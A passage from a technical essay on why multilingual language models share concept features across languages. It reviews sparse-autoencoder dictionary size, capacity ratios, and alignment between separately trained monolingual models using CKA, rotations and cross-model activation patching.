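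A large dictionary can cause the opposite error by hiding concept features that languages share. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary represents one concept as a combination of several narrower features. Suppose a model has 10,000 concepts and ten languages, and represents "petit" as smallness plus French. A dictionary could have one feature for each concept and each language, which makes 10,010 features, with two active for each word. Or it could have one for every combination, such as "small in French", which makes 100,000 features, with only one active for each word. Training rewards having few active features, so a large enough dictionary might learn the combinations.

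Changing the dictionary size while keeping the model the same tests whether features are shared because the dictionary has too few entries. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) did this for Gemma-3-27B, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. With a dictionary of about 16,000 features, overlap averaged 0.39 between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, compared with 0.13 between unrelated sentences. A dictionary of 262,000 features gave almost the same pattern. A shortage of dictionary entries therefore probably does not explain the sharing in this model, although 262,000 may still be too few to separate everything it represents. For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features across all layers.

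This check also helps interpret the comparison of Gemma models in two scripts. Every model there had a dictionary of the same size, which may have been relatively small for the largest model and so merged more of its features. But that merging should also have increased the overlap between unrelated sentences, which instead fell by half. In *Qwen-Scope*, the smaller model's dictionary had about 32,000 features and the larger model's had about 64,000. If anything, the bigger dictionary should have split more of the larger model's features and lowered its overlap, but its overlap was higher.

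The text used to train the autoencoder also affects which features it learns. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs mainly on English, so it had little opportunity to learn features specific to other languages. They checked that it also reconstructed text in other languages well, but it could have done so partly by combining English features.

Definitions of sharing can make an even larger difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* identifies only 540 language-specific features among two million in Llama 3.2 1B, or about 0.03%. In Llama 3.2 3B, Bogdanov and Huang found that about 95% of active features differed between languages. These results are compatible because a feature can respond to several languages without being active at the same point in the same problem in each language.

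*SharedSAE* (2026) offers a way to reduce some of these problems. It trains one dictionary for several models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each, so that the same feature can be identified in all of them. Applied to small and large models from one family, it could show whether a feature that is multilingual in one is also multilingual in the other. But a common dictionary could also hide a real difference if it represents separate English and French features in the large model with a single entry that suits the small model.

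### Features that miss a script

Researchers usually have a language model label features. Karne's study of labels tested whether a feature with a label such as "Olympic athletes" still fires when a sentence about them appears in another language or script. It selected features that had labels describing meaning and fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase. The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

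| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The selection favours English and Russian, but it does not favour either Serbian version over the other. Near the end of the network, features failed to activate on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one, although the words were identical. The same pattern appeared in the Gemma models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters.

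A feature shared by English and Russian may therefore cover a third language only partly, and its label does not show this. Failures were more common in forms that probably had less training text, and Serbian Cyrillic probably had the least. A shortage of parameters should favor reusing existing features most strongly for the rarest text, since separate features for it would seldom be useful. But reuse was least reliable there, perhaps because the model was trained on too little of this text to connect it to the existing features. Alternatively, a more general feature may fire instead, in which case the model still represents the meaning.

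### Capacity relative to what there is to learn

A larger model isn't necessarily less short of capacity, because it usually has more text to learn from. What matters for the capacity explanation is the ratio

ρ = C / S,

where C is the number of bits the model can store and S is the number of bits in its training text that would improve its predictions if it stored each of them once. If ρ is below 1, the model has to leave something out, and every duplicate displaces something useful. If ρ is well above 1, there is room for duplicates.

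At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store 2 billion bits. If its text contains 4 billion bits worth learning, ρ, the ratio of capacity to learnable content, is 0.5. A model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much to learn has the same ρ, so it should be under the same pressure to share features. This is the main reason that comparing finished models cannot refute the capacity explanation outright. Larger models may also train for longer or on better text, and they learn each language more thoroughly, which could raise sharing by more than the extra capacity lowers it.

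Researchers can calculate ρ when they generate the training data themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li made the necessary measurements with invented biographies, and Morris and colleagues made them with random data. For ordinary text, C is uncertain by about a factor of two, and S is much harder to estimate because most new text repeats what a model has already learned. The comparisons of finished models use parameter counts instead.

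The number of training tokens per parameter gives a very rough idea of how short of capacity a model is. Google trained the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model on 6 trillion tokens, or about 22,000 per parameter, and the 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion, or about 520 per parameter. The Qwen team reports training the Qwen3 family on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 4,500 for the 8-billion-parameter one. In both families, the smaller model was probably much shorter of capacity, yet the larger one shared more across languages.

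The scaling law in *ATLAS* also suggests that duplicate features raise the loss less as models grow. In that formula, the loss from limited size is proportional to about 1/N^0.45, where N is the number of parameters. Using c parameters on a duplicate therefore raises the loss by an amount proportional to c/N^1.45. A duplicate of fixed size raises the loss about 1/800 as much in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 80 million. The formula treats the loss from limited text separately, so training on more text does not cancel this reduction.

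A larger model may use more parameters for each concept, so its duplicates would take up more parameters than this calculation assumes. But to offset the fall completely, the number of parameters used for smallness would have to grow 800-fold in a model only 100 times as large. A more direct test would be to train models on the same multilingual text, with sizes ranging from clearly too small for the text to larger than it requires, and compare their shared features once they predict each language equally well.

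## Models trained separately on single languages

If a model trained only on German has representations that match those of a model trained only on English, competition between languages for capacity can't explain the match, because neither model had to fit two languages into its parameters. The match has to come from the text or from the way such networks learn.

A match between models trained separately on two languages would mean that training produces a similar layout of concepts from either language alone. A multilingual model that merges its languages would then be aligning layouts that are already similar. The match would not explain why the multilingual model has one feature for smallness instead of two.

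### English layers and other languages

For *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) trained a BERT model on English Wikipedia and then froze everything except its token vectors. They trained new token vectors on text in another language, again by having the model fill in hidden words. Next they taught the model a task with English examples, then swapped in the other language's vectors to test whether it could do the task in that language.

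The method mostly worked. On the sentence-reasoning test, its best version averaged 70.0% over 15 languages, compared with 71.1% for models trained on English and the other language together from the start. The gap was larger on question answering, where the basic method scored 61.1 and the jointly trained models 67.0, but adding small adapters for each new language closed almost all of it.

The English layers formed before the model had seen a second language, so their usefulness for Chinese or Swahili can't result from pressure to share. However, the second language had to use those layers, because most versions of the method allowed little else to change. The result shows that English layers work for other languages, but a model trained on Chinese alone might still develop different ones. Artetxe and colleagues partly tested this by training models on other languages and then giving them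 English token vectors. These models were about as good as English-trained ones at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but clearly worse at grammar, such as matching verbs to their subjects.

In *On the ability of monolingual models to learn language-agnostic representations*, De Souza, Nogueira and Lotufo (2021) took BERT models trained on English, German, Portuguese or Vietnamese and trained each one further on tasks in the other languages, without replacing its token vectors. On English question answering, the German, Portuguese and Vietnamese models scored between 76 and 79, compared with 88 for the English model and 22 for a model with no earlier training.

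The other results were less impressive. On German questions, the best foreign model scored 44 and the German one 69. On Vietnamese sentence reasoning, the German model (48%) did worse than a model with no earlier training (54%). English is also the language most likely to appear in web text collected for other languages, which may inflate the English scores. And earlier training might help by leaving the weights in a good general state, whatever concepts the model has learned. De Souza and colleagues tried to allow for this by training the models that had no earlier training for up to ten times as long on each task, but that may not remove the advantage completely.

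### Separate BERT models

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) first trained eight-layer models on English plus one other language, giving each language its own copy of some parts of the model. The table shows how well the models did on the sentence-reasoning test in the second language after learning the task in English. Guessing gives 33%.

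| Parts with a separate copy for each language | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| Layers 1–3 | 72.4% | 65.0% | 63.1% |
| Layers 1–6 | 61.9% | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| Token vectors and layers 1–6 | 51.6% | 35.8% | 34.4% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that representations of different languages have similar shapes, and that a model can use less of its "capacity budget" by aligning them. The table can't confirm the part about capacity because, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, separate layers both add capacity and prevent sharing. Either effect could have caused the collapse in the last two rows. Three private layers per language did little harm, even though they add a good deal of capacity.

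Researchers can test the other part, about similar shapes, with models that have never been trained together. Wu and colleagues trained separate BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. They ran a Chinese sentence through the first few layers of the Chinese model, rotated the result, and passed it to layers that had learned to find names or analyse grammar from the English model's representations. They calculated the rotation from 10,000 translated sentence pairs. This worked fairly well, though usually less well than using a model trained on both languages. The gap was larger for finding names than for analysing grammar.

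### Nine languages in nine models

The most thorough test so far is *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, by Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026). They used Goldfish, a family of small models each trained to predict the next token in one language. The main comparison covers all 36 pairs of English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Each model has 125 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. The models share an architecture but no vocabulary, parameters or training text.

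Almost any large text collection contains some foreign text, so Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each collection. At most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English collections were English. That is about 1 megabyte per model, which is too little to explain much.

The numbers inside two such models are not directly comparable, because the fifth dimension of the English model has nothing to do with the fifth dimension of the German one. Zhou and colleagues therefore used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares patterns of similarity. Take a thousand English sentences and their German translations. In the English model, calculate how similar each sentence's vector is to every other sentence's, after subtracting the average vector. This gives a table K with a million entries. Do the same in the German model to get a table L. Then

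CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating all the vectors in one model, or rescaling them by the same factor, does not change the score. As a control, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentences in one language so that none was paired with its translation.

The table gives average scores at the last layer for FLORES, a standard collection of translated sentences. Three other collections gave similar results.

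| What the vectors represent | Matched with translations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, with more weight on later tokens | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Sentences, with all tokens weighted equally | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Single words in their sentences | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Averaging the published scores for individual language pairs gives slightly higher values for the second row, 0.79 and 0.23, but the gap is almost the same.

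The last row is probably the most relevant to concept features such as smallness, and it shows a much weaker match. Some of the weakness may come from the software that paired words across languages, and some from differences in how languages divide up meanings. The vectors for a sentence and its translation can also match just because both represent the topic, and a model could represent topics in a standard way without having a standard feature for size.

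Related languages matched better. English and German scored 0.82, and Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Across the 36 pairs, difference in syntax was the best predictor of the score. If the match came purely from the world the texts describe, syntax shouldn't matter so much. Part of the match may therefore come from the languages themselves, although speakers of related languages also tend to live near each other and write about similar things.

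### One rotation

A high CKA score means that a simple transformation might line up the two models, but it doesn't show which one. Zhou and colleagues looked for a single rotation that would map the English model's sentence vectors onto the German model's, and did the same for every other pair. They fitted each rotation on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others.

After rotation, the nearest vector in the other language belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. Accuracy was 77.5% in a search among all 5,000 sentences. It was higher in the middle layers than in the last layer. At layer 8, accuracy in the larger search was 97.7% for English to Chinese and 92.2% for English to Arabic.

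A rotation can't create this kind of match by itself, since it preserves every distance and angle within the English model. Zhou and colleagues also tried a general linear map and a small neural network, which can stretch and bend the space. These came closer to the target vectors on average but found the right translation less often.

However, the match is far from complete. In four pairs that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, the difference remaining after rotation at layer 8 was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors. About nine tenths of its squared size lay outside the ten directions along which the target model's vectors vary most. So the models match well in their main directions of variation but poorly in the many minor ones, and a feature for a specific concept could easily be in either group.

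### Moving a fact between models

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether one model can use another's representations. They gave the English model a prompt about one country, such as "The capital of France is", and the German model a German prompt about another country, such as Japan. They took the English model's activations at the word "France", rotated them, and substituted them for the German model's activations at "Japan", from a chosen layer up to the last. If the German model's later computation treats the new activations as representing France, the probability of "Paris" should rise.

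The 30 countries gave 870 combinations for each target language. The probability of the English model's answer rose in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. As a ceiling, Zhou and colleagues used the target model's own activations for the other country, and the probability rose in 76% to 98% of cases. It rose in about 50% of cases with random activations that had the same overall statistics, and in fewer with unrotated English activations.

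They had calculated the rotations from whole sentences, mostly about other topics. The same rotations worked for other facts. The table shows success rates for English to German on the four relations with the most data.

| Relation | German model's own activations | Rotated English activations | Random activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City to country | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
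| Landmark to city | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Country to continent | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |

The rotated activations also did better than random ones for three other relations, such as invention to inventor, but each relation had only 56 to 132 cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

A success only requires the probability of "Paris" to rise, even if the German model still gives "Tokio" a far higher probability, so Zhou and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as flipping the prediction. The range of 66% to 85% also depends on choosing the best starting layer for each target language. In the table, which uses the same starting layer throughout, the German result for capitals is 80% rather than 85%.

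The measure also can't distinguish a rise in the probability of Paris from a rise for capital cities in general. Zhou and colleagues found that their general linear map raised the probability of both the new capital and the original one, often the original one more, so they left that map out of the main results. The rotation is less likely to cause this problem because it preserves the size of the activations, but comparing the two capitals would have been a better test for it too.

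Even with these reservations, the rotated activations would probably not do so much better than random ones unless the two models represented countries in similar ways. The models were trained separately, so neither benefited from matching the other.

### Whether the similarity scores are inflated

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyses a known weakness of CKA. Two unrelated sets of vectors get a score above zero, and the score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples, so wide models can look alike by chance. Deep models can too if researchers compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match, because more comparisons give more chances of a high score.

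Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples many times to find the score that chance alone would rarely exceed, then rescaled the scores so that this one became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. When they applied this correction to vision and language models, the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. This removed most of the CKA evidence for Huh and colleagues' Platonic hypothesis, but scores based on nearest neighbours hardly changed.

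The objection weakens Zhou and colleagues' results much less. They report the score for the last layer, not the best score from many layers, and their shuffled control directly measures how much of the score is due to chance. If the shuffled average is treated as the chance level, the corrected score would be about (0.78 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or 0.73, for sentences and 0.36 for single words. These are only estimates, because they shuffled each pair once and did not calculate a threshold from many shuffles.

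Comparisons of nearest neighbours have a different problem, because their results depend on the number of examples. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of images and captions with far more examples. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 pairs, but 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car, so it is the same for both models. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, and the language model's is a caption about the same make.

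Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision models and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Agreement held up much better between two vision models or two language models, which still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the large collections. But their example of a language-model pair is two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which probably learned from much the same text. The overlap between an English model and a German one could fall anywhere between that of a vision-language pair and that of two such similar language models.

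Zhou and colleagues searched among at most a few thousand sentences. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 77.5% when the number of candidates rose fivefold, and it might fall much further with a million candidates. Their results are good evidence that separate models arrange broad meanings alike, but weaker evidence that they make the same fine distinctions.

### From geometry to features

Every rotation in these experiments depends on translated sentences. The match is still real, because the test sentences were new and the rotation could not distort either model. But the translations supply information the models lack about which English direction corresponds to which German one. A multilingual model that shares features has learned this correspondence during training, often with few translations in its data. Similar geometry doesn't guarantee that this will happen, since Gaber and colleagues' two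 copies of English had similar geometry but stayed unmerged inside one model.

Similar geometry doesn't guarantee similar features either. Suppose two models place "ant", "shrimp", "elephant" and "whale" at the same distances from one another. One model might have a feature for size and a second feature for living in water, while the other model might have two features that each mix size with habitat. The distances can still match because they don't depend on which directions a model uses as features. The capital-city experiment has the same limitation, since it moved all the activations at a word rather than just one feature.

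In 2025, Zhou and Salhan proposed a direct test of whether models of different languages learn the same features. They would train sparse autoencoders on the models and match individual features by whether they are active on corresponding text. Their abstract gives no results. In other comparisons of separately trained models, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal* (2024) matched features across different language models and found significant similarities, and *Towards Universality* found that most features were similar in a transformer and in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. These comparisons varied the model but not the language, so they don't show whether English and German text lead to the same features.

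Separately trained models provide a better test of redundancy, one of the conditions for a natural latent, than a multilingual model does. If the English text and the German text are the parts of the data, each model is an independent attempt to recover the same variable. The experiment with capitals suggests that both models recovered something like the identity of a country, but it gives no evidence about mediation.

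### Compression within one language

Separate training does not rule out limited capacity in general, since two models could match because each had to compress its own language.

Alignment grew with training data, which fits this possibility. Zhou and colleagues compared Goldfish models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text per language, and the CKA scores rose at every step while the shuffled scores stayed low. The models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes have 39 million parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter each could store about 78 million bits. Five megabytes of text is only 40 million bits, even before compression. A model with 125 million parameters could store about 250 million bits, but 1,000 megabytes of text contains several times that even when well compressed. The CKA scores were therefore lowest for the models with the most spare capacity and highest for those with the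 least.

But a model trained on 5 megabytes of text also predicts its language poorly. Zhou and colleagues found that models that predicted text better also matched each other more closely, which they interpreted as support for the Platonic hypothesis. Training on more text improves a model's predictions and also leaves it with less spare capacity, so comparing the Goldfish models can't separate the two effects.

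Training larger models on the same text could show whether compression or better learning causes the match between separately trained models. The match should weaken once a model has ample capacity if compression causes it, but not if better learning does. Zhou and colleagues say that alignment increases with model size, but the larger models in the Goldfish family were also trained on more text.

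They also compared five models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different developers, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The average CKA score was 0.71, against 0.18 for shuffled sentences, and every pair scored well above its control. The five models differ in vocabulary and training data, and most differ in architecture, so the similarity is not specific to the Goldfish models. Some of the five may not be strictly monolingual, since the check for English text did not cover them. The Italian model was probably trained on a good deal of English, and the Polish one has the architecture of the multilingual Qwen2.5 and may have started from its weights. The three pairs among the English, Chinese and Portuguese models still average 0.74.

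English and Chinese, the only pair in both comparisons, score about 0.8 in the Goldfish models and 0.70 in models with eleven times as many parameters. The compression account predicts such a drop, but the larger models were also trained on different text using a different procedure. Even two models of the same language from different developers matched less well in their middle layers than in their early or late layers.

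If compression is responsible, that would not be evidence against natural latents. It would also be a different explanation from Dufter and Schütze's, because a model trained only on German doesn't have to fit English into its limited capacity.

### What joint training changes

Wu and colleagues compared CKA similarity scores between their separate BERT models, which already matched fairly well, with scores between languages within bilingual models. The bilingual models scored only slightly higher. The difference was smaller for less similar languages, so using one model for a pair such as English and Chinese did little to make the representations more similar. However, CKA ignores rotation, and the main effect of joint training may be to align the orientations of the two languages' representations.

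Training on a second language can also change how a model represents the first. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) studied this in 40 models of 310 million parameters each, some trained only on English and others on English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, French and Persian. For each comparison, the researchers used 3,000 common English words to rotate an English-only model's representations to align with those of a bilingual model. They then placed 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white, and measured how much each concept's position differed between the two models.

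Two English-only models that start from different random weights also differ somewhat, so that difference was subtracted. A result above zero means the bilingual model's English differs by more than the chance variation between training runs. The table shows the median over the eight languages. The scale has no fixed maximum, so the numbers are mainly useful for comparing rows.

| English training steps (English-only model / bilingual model) | Total training steps | English documents | Median shift |
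|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | The same | 0.16 |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | Different | 0.18 |
| 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | The same | 0.53 |
| 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | Different | 0.32 |

The first two rows control for English exposure. A bilingual model usually sees less English than a monolingual one, and it might misplace concepts just because it has learned English less well. In these rows, both models had the same amount of English training and a shift remained, so less English is not the whole explanation. It probably contributes, because the shifts are larger in the last two rows, where the English-only model saw twice as much English as the bilingual one.

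Even with this control, the bilingual model in the first two rows trained for twice as many steps in total, and additional training on any data might shift its English concepts. In the last two rows, both models trained for the same total number of steps, so the bilingual model saw less English. No comparison between a bilingual and an English-only model can match both total training and the amount of English. Training a model on English plus random tokens, or on English plus a cloned copy of English, would help to show whether the shift depends on the meanings in the second language.

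The shift may look like forced merging. English speakers associate wedding dresses with white, while Chinese tradition favours red. A single representation of the concept might fall somewhere between the two, which would make the model's predictions worse in both languages.

There is little evidence for this reading. Mukherjee and colleagues list competition for parameters as one possible cause, along with differences in word meaning and in which words occur together, and say their controls do not identify the mechanism. They show that the same concept can move in opposite directions depending on the second language, but not that it generally moves towards that language's usage. They also did not test whether the shift affects what the models write.

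The timing of the shift is evidence against a shortage of parameters as its cause. The shift was already present at the first checkpoint, after 500 steps or about 17 million tokens. Even at 16 bits per token, that is about 270 million bits of text, less than half of what 310 million parameters can hold at 2 bits each. Updates from one language can disturb what a model has learned about another long before the model reaches its capacity.

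The shift may also be small. It was largest in the middle layers, where studies of multilingual models find the most shared features. But when Mukherjee and colleagues compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, the disagreement between bilingual and English-only models was only 0.015 greater than between two English-only models. The difference was 0.029 for the token vectors, so by this measure the layers that process context changed less than the input did. Each bilingual model was also trained only once, and all the models were the same size. If limited capacity forces languages to share features, the shift should shrink as the models grow, so repeating the comparison at several sizes would be the clearest test.
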